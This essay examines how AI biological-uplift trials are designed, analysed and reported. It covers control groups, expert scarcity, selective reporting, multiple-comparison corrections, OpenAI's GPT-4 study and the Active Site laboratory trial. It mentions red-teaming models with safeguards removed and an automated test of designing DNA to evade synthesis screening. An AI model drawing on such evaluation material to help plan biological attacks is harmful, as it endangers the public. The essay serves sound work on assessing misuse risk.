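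Anthropic tested more qualified people for its Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026). Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus that scientists had already made and described. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. If all 28 used their full time, they worked 448 hours in total, not counting the time spent on grading.

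Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 of these critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. It would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocols had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists added little or nothing to what the model could do without them. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult for experts.

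Anthropic has run further trials since, and most of them had no internet-only group:

| Model tested | Task | People with the model | People with only the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Virus protocol | 12 (and 10 with Opus 4.6) | 6 |
| Mythos Preview | Plan for a catastrophic biological attack | 10 | None |
| Mythos 5 | Plan for a catastrophic biological attack | 5 teams of three | None |
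| Mythos 5 | Plan involving a new chemical agent | 7 | 3 |
| Mythos 5 | Defence against a crop disease | 6 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | Defence against a crop disease | 5 biologists, each with an AI specialist | None |

Without a control group, graders have to judge how much the model helped from the plans and from what participants tell them. A control group of three people is not much better, since one unusually good chemist could change the apparent uplift considerably. It is still tempting to leave out the control group to save money, because it needs the same scarce experts as the AI group and by itself provides no information about the new model.

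The crop disease exercise instead tested whether AI lets a general biologist match a specialist. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and called this the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching the CB-2 threshold. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance 20% of the time.

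When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Together, the exercises suggest that the gap between generalists and specialists is small when both have AI. They can't show how much AI narrowed the gap, because no team worked without AI.

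Experts also disagree. In the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it zero. With only three opinions, it is hard to tell whether the third expert was harsh, worked on a different problem or used the model badly. MCNAIR agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but objects to the decision depending so heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts. It wants Anthropic to recruit more experts and let outsiders check the evidence.

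Finally, researchers need specialists when they prepare their results for publication, because somebody who understands the biology has to decide which details are safe to print. The study by Scale AI and SecureBio reported mostly combined results and left out operational details.

### Cheaper substitutes

When researchers can't get enough experts, they often use students or junior staff. This works well if the threat model concerns people like them. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most future studies to rely on college students, who they assume are already motivated and familiar with AI. Anthropic had its own STEM fellows help red-team Mythos 5.1, and their plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions, so a poor plan may reflect the person's limits as much as the model's. Using students as graders is riskier,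 because they may reject an unusual method that works or accept a familiar one that doesn't.

Experts have to check samples of automated grades, particularly when an answer is unusual, because automated grading is fast and consistent but can reward the wrong thing. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 77%, slightly below the older Mythos Preview's 81%. Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5 was less capable; its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic has also lost confidence in an automated test in which models design DNA to get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order, and it intends to stop using the test. The grader may fail some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus.

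Researchers can use estimates of human time in place of a control group with very little effort. In the June crop disease exercise, graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams finished in 16 hours. At eight hours a day, the average estimate implies that AI made the work about 36 times faster, or about 18 times if the graders meant one person's working days, since each team had two people. But the graders' figure, like the 20 hours in the simulated network attack, is only an estimate. Experts may overestimate how long a colleague would need, or assume the colleague would write an equally long document when a shorter one would do. In September, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but they were also guessing, because they had not tried to do it that way.

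Reusing old results saves the most expert time, since new participants only have to test the new model, but it risks comparing trials run under different conditions. In an earlier version of the virus protocol trial, biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The extra day might explain why the group with the older model did better, as might differences between the people in two groups of ten.

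Anthropic also compares its models with 57 people who have attempted a biological design problem since 2018. MCNAIR objects that these people had an estimated 2 to 10 times the resources of Mythos 5.1, which could make the model look weaker than it is. An old baseline also becomes less useful as experts start using AI in their ordinary work, because it no longer describes what they can do.

Red-teaming and human trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It then used automated scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the released one. Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This is sensible if a stronger model has already been through one, but it makes each completed trial more important.

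### Whether to test novices or experts

The scarcity of experts has sharpened a disagreement about whom to test. The best argument for novices is that there are so many of them. The number of extra successful attacks that AI causes depends on

people in the group × share who want to attack × uplift

Suppose one person in a million would want to kill on a large scale. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, and 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 Americans with biology PhDs. An uplift of 0.01 percentage points among the 300 would add as many attacks as an uplift of 15 points among the PhDs. Novices are also easier to study, because they start with similarly little knowledge, so random assignment can produce fairly equal groups without enormous numbers of participants.

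The argument for testing experts is that they will probably benefit first. They know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model may help them past a particular obstacle long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. If researchers wait for novices to succeed, the warning may come too late. Some past attackers also had advanced training. People with graduate degrees ran the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The multiplication above assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attack and that the uplift for novices is above zero. For a very hard task, novice uplift could stay at zero for years.

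The evidence is mixed on whether experts or less knowledgeable users benefit more from AI assistance. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model, and in the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply not notice its mistakes outside their own field.

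Laboratory evidence would help settle this, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial that compares experts with and without a language model. The Los Alamos pilot and the much larger, eight-week Active Site trial both tested novices. Anthropic's trials tested PhD-level biologists, but had them write plans rather than do laboratory work.

Experts vary so much in ability that chance could easily put more of the stronger ones in one group. A researcher three years out of a PhD and the head of a virology laboratory may both count as experts. A crossover design would reduce this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each would do one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half would start with AI. But this design needs two equally difficult tasks, which means more piloting by specialists, and some participants would carry over what they learned from the first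 task to the second.

Testing experts is useful for early warning, and novices are still worth testing because so many potential attackers are novices. People with undergraduate science degrees, whom Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers, fall between these two groups and have been neglected. They know more biology than most participants in the novice trials and are far easier to recruit than virologists.

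## How selective reporting distorts the comparison

Researchers can run a well-matched comparison and still mislead people by publishing only part of it. Selective reporting means publishing some outcomes, runs, groups or studies and not others, in a way that depends on the results. The team behind the coffee machine trial would be reporting selectively if it timed the repairs, saw that the assistant slowed people down and left the times out. If it decided beforehand to record only whether each machine works, it would learn less but wouldn't bias the result.

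Selective reporting can overstate or understate how much AI helps attackers. In most fields people worry about overstatement, because journals and newspapers prefer striking results. In this field, an alarming finding attracts attention and supports calls for regulation, but a company about to release a model benefits from a finding of no uplift.

### Choosing what to report

The choice of which outcome to report can make an assistant's effect look large or small. Suppose the assistant raises the share of people who diagnose the fault correctly from 50% to 90%, but raises the share who get the machine working only from 40% to 45%. The reported uplift is 40 percentage points if the report covers only diagnoses, but 5 if it covers only working machines.

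Two OpenAI system cards from 2024 may show a similar problem, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk. In August, OpenAI reported that novices answering long questions about biological threats scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o. In September, its system card for a newer model, o1-preview, reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% on what seems to be the same test, and didn't mention novices. Someone who read only the second document would have thought GPT-4o was no help with such questions. The blog acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between.

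Developers also choose which version of a model to report on and what to compare it with. OpenAI argued that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make a weapon because a model can't replace the laboratory skills required. Its evidence included a multiple-choice test about correcting laboratory procedures. The chart in the system card showed a near-final version of the model scoring 74.5%, and OpenAI noted that the finished model scored 81%. It left out the score of about 79% that the test's creators had reported for experts with internet access, which was higher than the near-final version's score but slightly lower than the finished model's. For a second test, OpenAI gave neither an expert score nor a score for the finished model.

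These omissions made o1-preview look safer, though there is no evidence that OpenAI intended this. The blog's author credits OpenAI with publishing enough for an outsider to find the gaps. Other companies published much less, according to the author, so any omissions in their reports would be harder to find.

Choosing which runs to report matters most for AI agents. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute published both numbers. The agent would have looked reliable if the institute had described only the three successes, or harmless if it had described only one typical failure.

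Subgroups give researchers even more results to choose from. In one scenario of RAND's study, a team using one of the two language models scored 41% higher than the internet-only team. In another, a team using the same model scored 34% lower. Either comparison alone could have supported a confident claim, but RAND published the scores of all twelve main teams.

Researchers can also change the score that counts as success. For example, if two groups of equal size write plans that graders mark out of ten, 12 people with AI and 6 without it might score at least 7, while only one person in each group scores at least 9. The success rate would then be twice as high with AI if the pass mark were 7, but the same in both groups if it were 9.

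A report that describes only successful AI-assisted attacks leaves out how many people failed with AI and how many succeeded without it. It could describe all 21 people who fixed their coffee machines with the assistant and never mention the 12 who managed without it. This usually exaggerates uplift. Outside the laboratory, selective reporting can also hide some uplift, because the most skilful attackers may never be noticed.

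The last way to distort a single study is to correct one group's data but not the other's. Suppose that three machines in each group of thirty turn out to have a crack that nobody could have repaired. The result depends on where the researchers remove them:

| Machines removed | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| From both groups | 78% | 44% | 33 points |
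| From the AI group only | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| From the control group only | 70% | 44% | 26 points |

Researchers can make this mistake in good faith, since people tend to look for faults in results that surprise them. If the AI group does worse than expected, researchers may check that group's machines without thinking to check the other group's.

### Many tests and the Bonferroni correction

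Selection can do damage even when every number is accurate, because a large enough set of tests will nearly always contain something striking. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If AI makes no difference, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

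A team that measures 20 outcomes and publishes only the one significant result will appear to have found an effect, even if there is none. If no real effects existed and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. Outcomes from the same people are rarely independent, since someone who writes an accurate plan will often write a complete one too. This usually lowers the chance, but it can still be far above 5%.

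The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. Researchers divide the 5% by the number of tests and call a result significant only if it passes the lower threshold. For 20 tests the threshold is 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. The price is that they miss real effects more often. The last column of this table follows a real effect that a single test at the ordinary threshold would detect 80% of the time:

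| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Corrected threshold | Chance of detecting the real effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 46% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% | 27% |

The false-alarm column assumes independent tests. The last column assumes large samples and one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A researcher who wants to find no uplift can measure many outcomes and correct strictly for testing all of them, which looks careful but makes a null result much more likely.

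### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

Public argument over this trade-off began in early 2024, after OpenAI published the GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier. The model is long out of date, but the argument applies to any study with several outcomes.

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards.

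Participants attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. They worked through them in random order within a supervised five-hour session. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking schemes. Graders did not know who had used GPT-4. They scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10, and OpenAI recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found each task.

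The average differences between people with GPT-4 and people with only the internet were:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 points | +0.25 points |
| Completeness | +0.82 points | +0.41 points |
| Innovation | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

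OpenAI acknowledges that the gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down, since language models write long answers. The accuracy score gave no credit for later steps to anyone who missed an early one. Walsh objected that a person who made one early mistake could score about the same as a person who got everything wrong, which would hide some of the help that AI gave. The results also don't show that experts benefit more than students from the same model, because the two groups used different versions.

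Participants in the control group faced disqualification for using any generative AI, but OpenAI kept people in the AI group who never opened GPT-4. This difference is defensible because the study measured the effect of having access, and a real attacker might ignore the model too. But if many people in the control group had cheated, removing them would have left a group that no longer resembled the AI group, which could have distorted the comparison.

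OpenAI ran a one-sided test for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two types of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI didn't state the corrected threshold, which would be 0.1% if the correction covered all 50 comparisons and 0.5% if it covered only the ten for accuracy.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction. It didn't specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both groups combined.

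OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it treated as a level of concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that score on almost every task, but the differences were again not significant. The results were similar with a pass mark of 7, and on all but one task too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful comparison. Because OpenAI published results for several pass marks, readers have no reason to suspect that it picked the most convenient one.

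### The dispute over the threshold

Within days, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate, so he thought one uncorrected test of total accuracy was enough. By OpenAI's own account, that test would have been significant. Marcus thought the error was probably unintentional but understated the risk.

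The argument for dropping the correction is strong if total accuracy was the planned test. Total accuracy is the first outcome on OpenAI's list, and OpenAI's main conclusion is only about accuracy. But OpenAI reported no primary outcome, so readers can't confirm that it would have relied on accuracy if completeness or speed had shown a larger effect. Dropping the correction because one test would then be statistically significant is also a way of selecting a result.

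Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips landing the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Coin flips are independent, though, and the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If slightly better experts had landed in the AI group by chance, all five results would have leaned the same way. He also applied the test to the experts after seeing both sets of results. If a clean sweep by either experts or students would have counted, the probability rises to

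1 − (31/32)² = 6%

which is above the usual threshold even if the tasks were independent.

Marcus also pointed to the formulation task, in which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the pass mark, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He said the data could be read as showing that GPT-4 made experts four times more likely to succeed. The difference is 12 percentage points on one of five tasks, with a p-value of 0.35 by Fisher's exact test. Marcus reasonably wanted a larger study of experts with one pre-registered test, and the existing data justify little more than that.

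He wrongly claimed that OpenAI had not named its statistical test. OpenAI describes the test in an appendix and reports there that a second type of test gave the same results. It does not appear to have replied to him publicly.

The best defence of OpenAI is that it did make dozens of comparisons. Without a correction, 50 independent tests would produce a false alarm for a harmless model 92% of the time. OpenAI wanted the study to lead to a tripwire, a test that warns the company when a model becomes dangerous, and such a test would be useless if it nearly always went off for harmless models.

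However, a very strict correction makes the tripwire more likely to miss real dangers. OpenAI itself wrote that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. Suppose a company tests 100 models, and 10 of them provide a real uplift of the size used in the table above. A single test at the 5% threshold would catch 8 of the 10 and raise 4 or 5 false alarms among the other 90. At the 0.1% threshold, the same test would catch about 3 and raise almost no false alarms. The stricter threshold avoids 4 or 5 false alarms but misses about 5 more dangerous models, which would be worthwhile only if an unnecessary delay or extra safeguard did more harm than releasing a dangerous model without protection.

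Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing one primary outcome in advance, testing it at the ordinary threshold, and reporting everything else as exploratory. OpenAI had not publicly done this, so the fairest choice was probably to report the total accuracy result and its uncertainty next to the corrected results instead of in a footnote. Readers could then have judged whether that result would remain significant under a milder correction, such as one for the five outcomes.

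OpenAI and Marcus disagreed less on substance than they seemed to. OpenAI concluded that the research version of GPT-4 might increase experts' access to information about biological threats, and Marcus thought it probably did. Much of this uncertainty was missing from press coverage. Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk of helping people create biological threats", which OpenAI had not claimed. The study had 25 people in each group and could detect only very large effects, so the lack of significance was weak evidence of safety even before the correction.

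### Trials that nobody publishes

When a whole study goes unpublished, readers can't dispute it as they could a footnote, and the published studies may give a misleading picture even if each of them is honest.

Suppose AI raises the success rate on some task from 40% to 50%, and many teams measure this with 30 people in each group. Their results will vary a lot by chance, and only about 12% of the teams will observe the uplift of about 25 points needed for statistical significance. If only those teams publish, the average published uplift will be roughly 30 points, three times the true figure. If only the other teams publish, the average will be about 7 points, which is closer to the true 10, but every paper will report no significant uplift, and people who count papers will conclude that AI doesn't help.

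Paskov and colleagues provide some evidence of how many studies go unpublished. Their interviewees discussed 16 studies, of which nine were published, four were under review, and three will probably stay unpublished because of commercial or security concerns. Those three make up nearly one in five, and the true share could well be higher because the search for interviewees started from published work and hardly reached AI companies. Paskov and colleagues do not report how many of the three studies concerned misuse, or what those studies found.

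The reason for withholding a study affects the direction of the bias. Security concerns are most pressing when a study has found something dangerous, so withholding studies for that reason probably makes the published evidence look too reassuring. Commercial secrecy could bias the evidence in either direction. A company might hide an alarming result that would delay a release, or a disappointing one from a model it hoped to sell to biologists.

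Sometimes readers know that a trial exists but not its results. In the o1-preview system card, OpenAI mentioned that it was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Planned Obsolescence criticised the company for releasing the model before finishing this work and without preliminary results. The following year, Los Alamos researchers published their ten-person pilot, described above, which used the related model o1. The pilot may have come out of this work. If so, the results were late rather than suppressed, but outsiders could not have known that on the day of the release.

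Outside researchers can protect themselves with a contract that guarantees their right to publish, as one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended. But a team that depends on a company for access to its model may not be able to insist on one. Walsh described a related dilemma in which companies that fund their own studies appear to have a conflict of interest, while independent groups often can't get unreleased or modified models, such as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts.

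### Omissions for safety and for convenience

Refusing to share data may be the responsible choice in this field, even though it would look suspicious in most sciences. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking schemes because they could help an attacker, which was a sensible precaution against biological weapons. But this secrecy, like the secrecy around Anthropic's rubric, prevents outsiders from judging how dangerous a gain of 0.88 points is.

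A company can plausibly cite safety as its reason for withholding a marking scheme, but not for leaving out a significance threshold. A careful company and one with something to hide would both withhold the marking scheme and cite safety, so the stated reason is almost no evidence of which kind of company wrote the report.

The more a model helps attackers in a trial, the stronger the safety case for keeping the details private, and the more the company stands to lose commercially by publishing them. People inside the company may not know whether the safety or the commercial motive led to the decision.

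Keeping a study small can serve both caution and a company's self-interest. OpenAI limited its experiment to 100 people partly because every participant would learn something about biological threats, and partly because of cost and time. The first reason is a good one, but the small sample also made the study less likely to find a significant effect of OpenAI's own product. These facts are consistent with either motive, so determining which one OpenAI acted on would require someone who has no stake in the answer and has seen what the company left out.

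## One laboratory trial, its possible headlines and its reanalysis

The Active Site trial is the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers named a primary outcome in advance, then published their other outcomes and their analysis code. Someone looking for a headline could have used the results to argue that AI didn't help novices, that it clearly helped them, or almost anything in between.

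### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site is a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. As *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports, half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. There were 39 sessions of four hours, and the average participant attended 37, so

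153 × 37 × 4 = 22,644 participant-hours

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $84 for each of those hours, according to a senior author writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Four people worked on it for more than a year.

The threat model was a novice, working without a teacher, who wants the laboratory skills to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose five harmless proxy tasks. Participants first practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need. They could try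 each task as often as they liked. An ethics board approved the plans.

All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The 76 people in the control group could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI summaries in search engines. Nobody in either group could send messages or post questions on forums. In the exit survey, four people in the control group reported using AI at least once, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

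An independent statistician assigned participants to the two groups using a public source of random numbers. Two coordinators with no role in scoring collected the samples, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before measuring them, so the scorers couldn't tell whose work they were scoring. The researchers registered the trial before it began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after it started, but before the analysts could see which results belonged to which group.

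### Five results from the same people

The same participants produced all of these results:

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | Primary outcome |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | Planned secondary outcome |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | Planned supporting analysis |
| Monitored steps at which the group was ahead | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Exploratory |
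| Pooled success ratio for a typical task | 1.42 times the rate without AI | – | Devised after seeing the results |

The AI group did no better on the primary outcome. Its success rate was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for the group without AI, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The researchers had publicly committed to this test, so it should come first in any summary. But the result depends on only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

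The cell culture result looks much better for AI. Among everyone in the trial, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because people were randomly assigned before they attended, so if AI affected who gave up, the regular attenders in the two groups may no longer be alike. That test was also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

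The researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task measured a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have set the significance threshold at 1.25%, which neither cell culture result meets. Cell culture is still the trial's best evidence that AI helped. The AI group also needed fewer attempts, and its average time to success was about six days shorter. That average counts people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the study, so it partly repeats the difference in success rates.

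The result for individual steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, though it sounds the most impressive, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that was merely readier to get started would lead at many steps. If each of the 22 steps were a separate coin flip, a given group would lead on 21 or more about once in 180,000 trials. The researchers used a statistical model based on each participant's furthest step, which gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. One step in virus production also used an easier cut-off than the milestone the researchers had registered for that task. Ten people in each group reached the registered milestone.

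The pooled ratio comes from a model that the researchers built after finding that too few people had completed the harder tasks. The model estimates each person's skill and assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so the tasks with many successes help to estimate AI's effect on the others. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

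For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw counts give 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses the other results. Using them is reasonable if AI helps with different laboratory tasks in similar ways, but the primary comparison does not need that assumption.

Together, the results suggest that AI probably helped novices a little, most clearly with cell culture, although the number who finished the core tasks showed no benefit. Readers can reach this conclusion because they know how many comparisons there were and when the researchers chose them. They would probably have been too alarmed if they had seen only the cell culture result for regular attenders, and might have been too reassured if they had seen only the primary outcome.

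### How other people reported it

Several short accounts of the trial reported one of these results without its context. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, gives the success rate with AI but omits the 55% rate without it. A reader could easily assume the whole 69% was due to AI, but the article itself mentions that the trial found no significant overall improvement.

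Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported the primary outcome, which was no significant uplift and one fewer success with AI than without it. That is a much better choice for a short account, though it doesn't show whether the trial was large enough to find an effect.

More specialised accounts contain smaller errors. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post by an author affiliated with the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in step-by-step progress, but the estimate refers to success on a whole task. Active Site's own summary for general readers counts 16 of 17 steps, while the paper counts 21 of 22. In its discussion of the primary outcome, the summary also gives an uplift range of 0.69 to 2.4, which comes from the later model. The plain comparison of the two groups gives 0.24 to 2.62, so the summary makes the result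 look more precise and a serious hindrance from AI seem less likely.

### Too few successes

The trial had low statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had used pilot simulations to choose the number of participants:

| Task | Assumed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
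| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the assumed rates, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the effect with about 75 people in each group. The control group did about as well as expected at cell culture, but much worse than expected at the other two tasks. The researchers had expected AI to help most with cloning, but cloning was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse than the control group.

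With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes out of 77 for a significant result under the test the researchers used. The researchers estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have missed the effect of a model that nearly doubled the number of novices who finished.

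Forecasters made the same mistake as the researchers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it, though 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

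Whether the trial refutes these predictions depends on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The median forecaster expected a gain of 15 percentage points, well above the trial's upper confidence limit of 6.9. As a ratio, the same forecast is 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25, which falls within the confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not help large numbers of novices complete all three tasks in eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they doubled the very small number who did.

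The METR post argues that the low success rate in the control group is itself useful, because experts had disagreed for years about what novices could do alone. Anyone planning a later trial now has a measured rate to start from.

### Changes during the trial

The researchers changed several rules after registering the trial. On the second day, they added an easier standard for the practice task because so few people were passing that hardly anyone could have moved on. Before the first cloning samples came in, they cut the amount of DNA participants had to produce to a fifth of the original, to suit the equipment's capacity. After the trial ended, they also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth. They explained that participants had received too little starting material to make the original amount, and they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve.

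The last change matters most because it affects the primary outcome. The researchers lowered the pass mark after the work was finished, which would be a serious warning sign in many studies, but they did so before they knew which samples came from which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either one. It could still have favoured one group by chance, and with only nine people completing the core tasks, one or two borderline samples would matter. A table showing the primary outcome at both thresholds would let readers judge this.

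They also replaced the registered statistical test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded. This could not have affected the main conclusion, because a one-sided test for a benefit can't give a significant result when the AI group does worse.

The models available to the AI group also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the group got each new model on the same day, so the comparison with the control group remains fair. But participants could switch freely between the available models, so the trial cannot show how much any one of them helped.

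### Why AI did not help more

One explanation for the weak uplift is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe healthy cells, but a beginner may still not recognise them under a microscope. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

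Another possibility is that participants used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. The METR post gives this as an example of how slowly people may learn to use AI well. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that they often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task to try to work out how much this had mattered (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Both organisations had helped with the original trial, so this was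 more a second look by people close to it than an outside audit.

Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and find a suitable way to join them. This part can be done entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having made a correct request. Only 12 completed the task. These counts suggested that most people had known what to do but failed at the physical lab work.

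Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them. The notebooks recorded what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

| AI group in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Originally counted as requesting the correct ones | 56 |
| Used a correct combination in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
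| Completed the task | 12 |

Thirty-one of the 60 participants had a plan that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The success rate at the bench was 21% when measured against the original 56, and 41% when measured against the 29 with a workable plan. This is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. The trial's original paper had already reported that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the notebooks give a better idea of how many people worked from a faulty plan.

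The 41% may overestimate how well the whole group could have done with correct advice. People who found the right combination may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. Counting only the last attempt could also attribute some failures to bad plans when laboratory mistakes caused them. For example, someone who started with the right pieces, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having had a bad plan.

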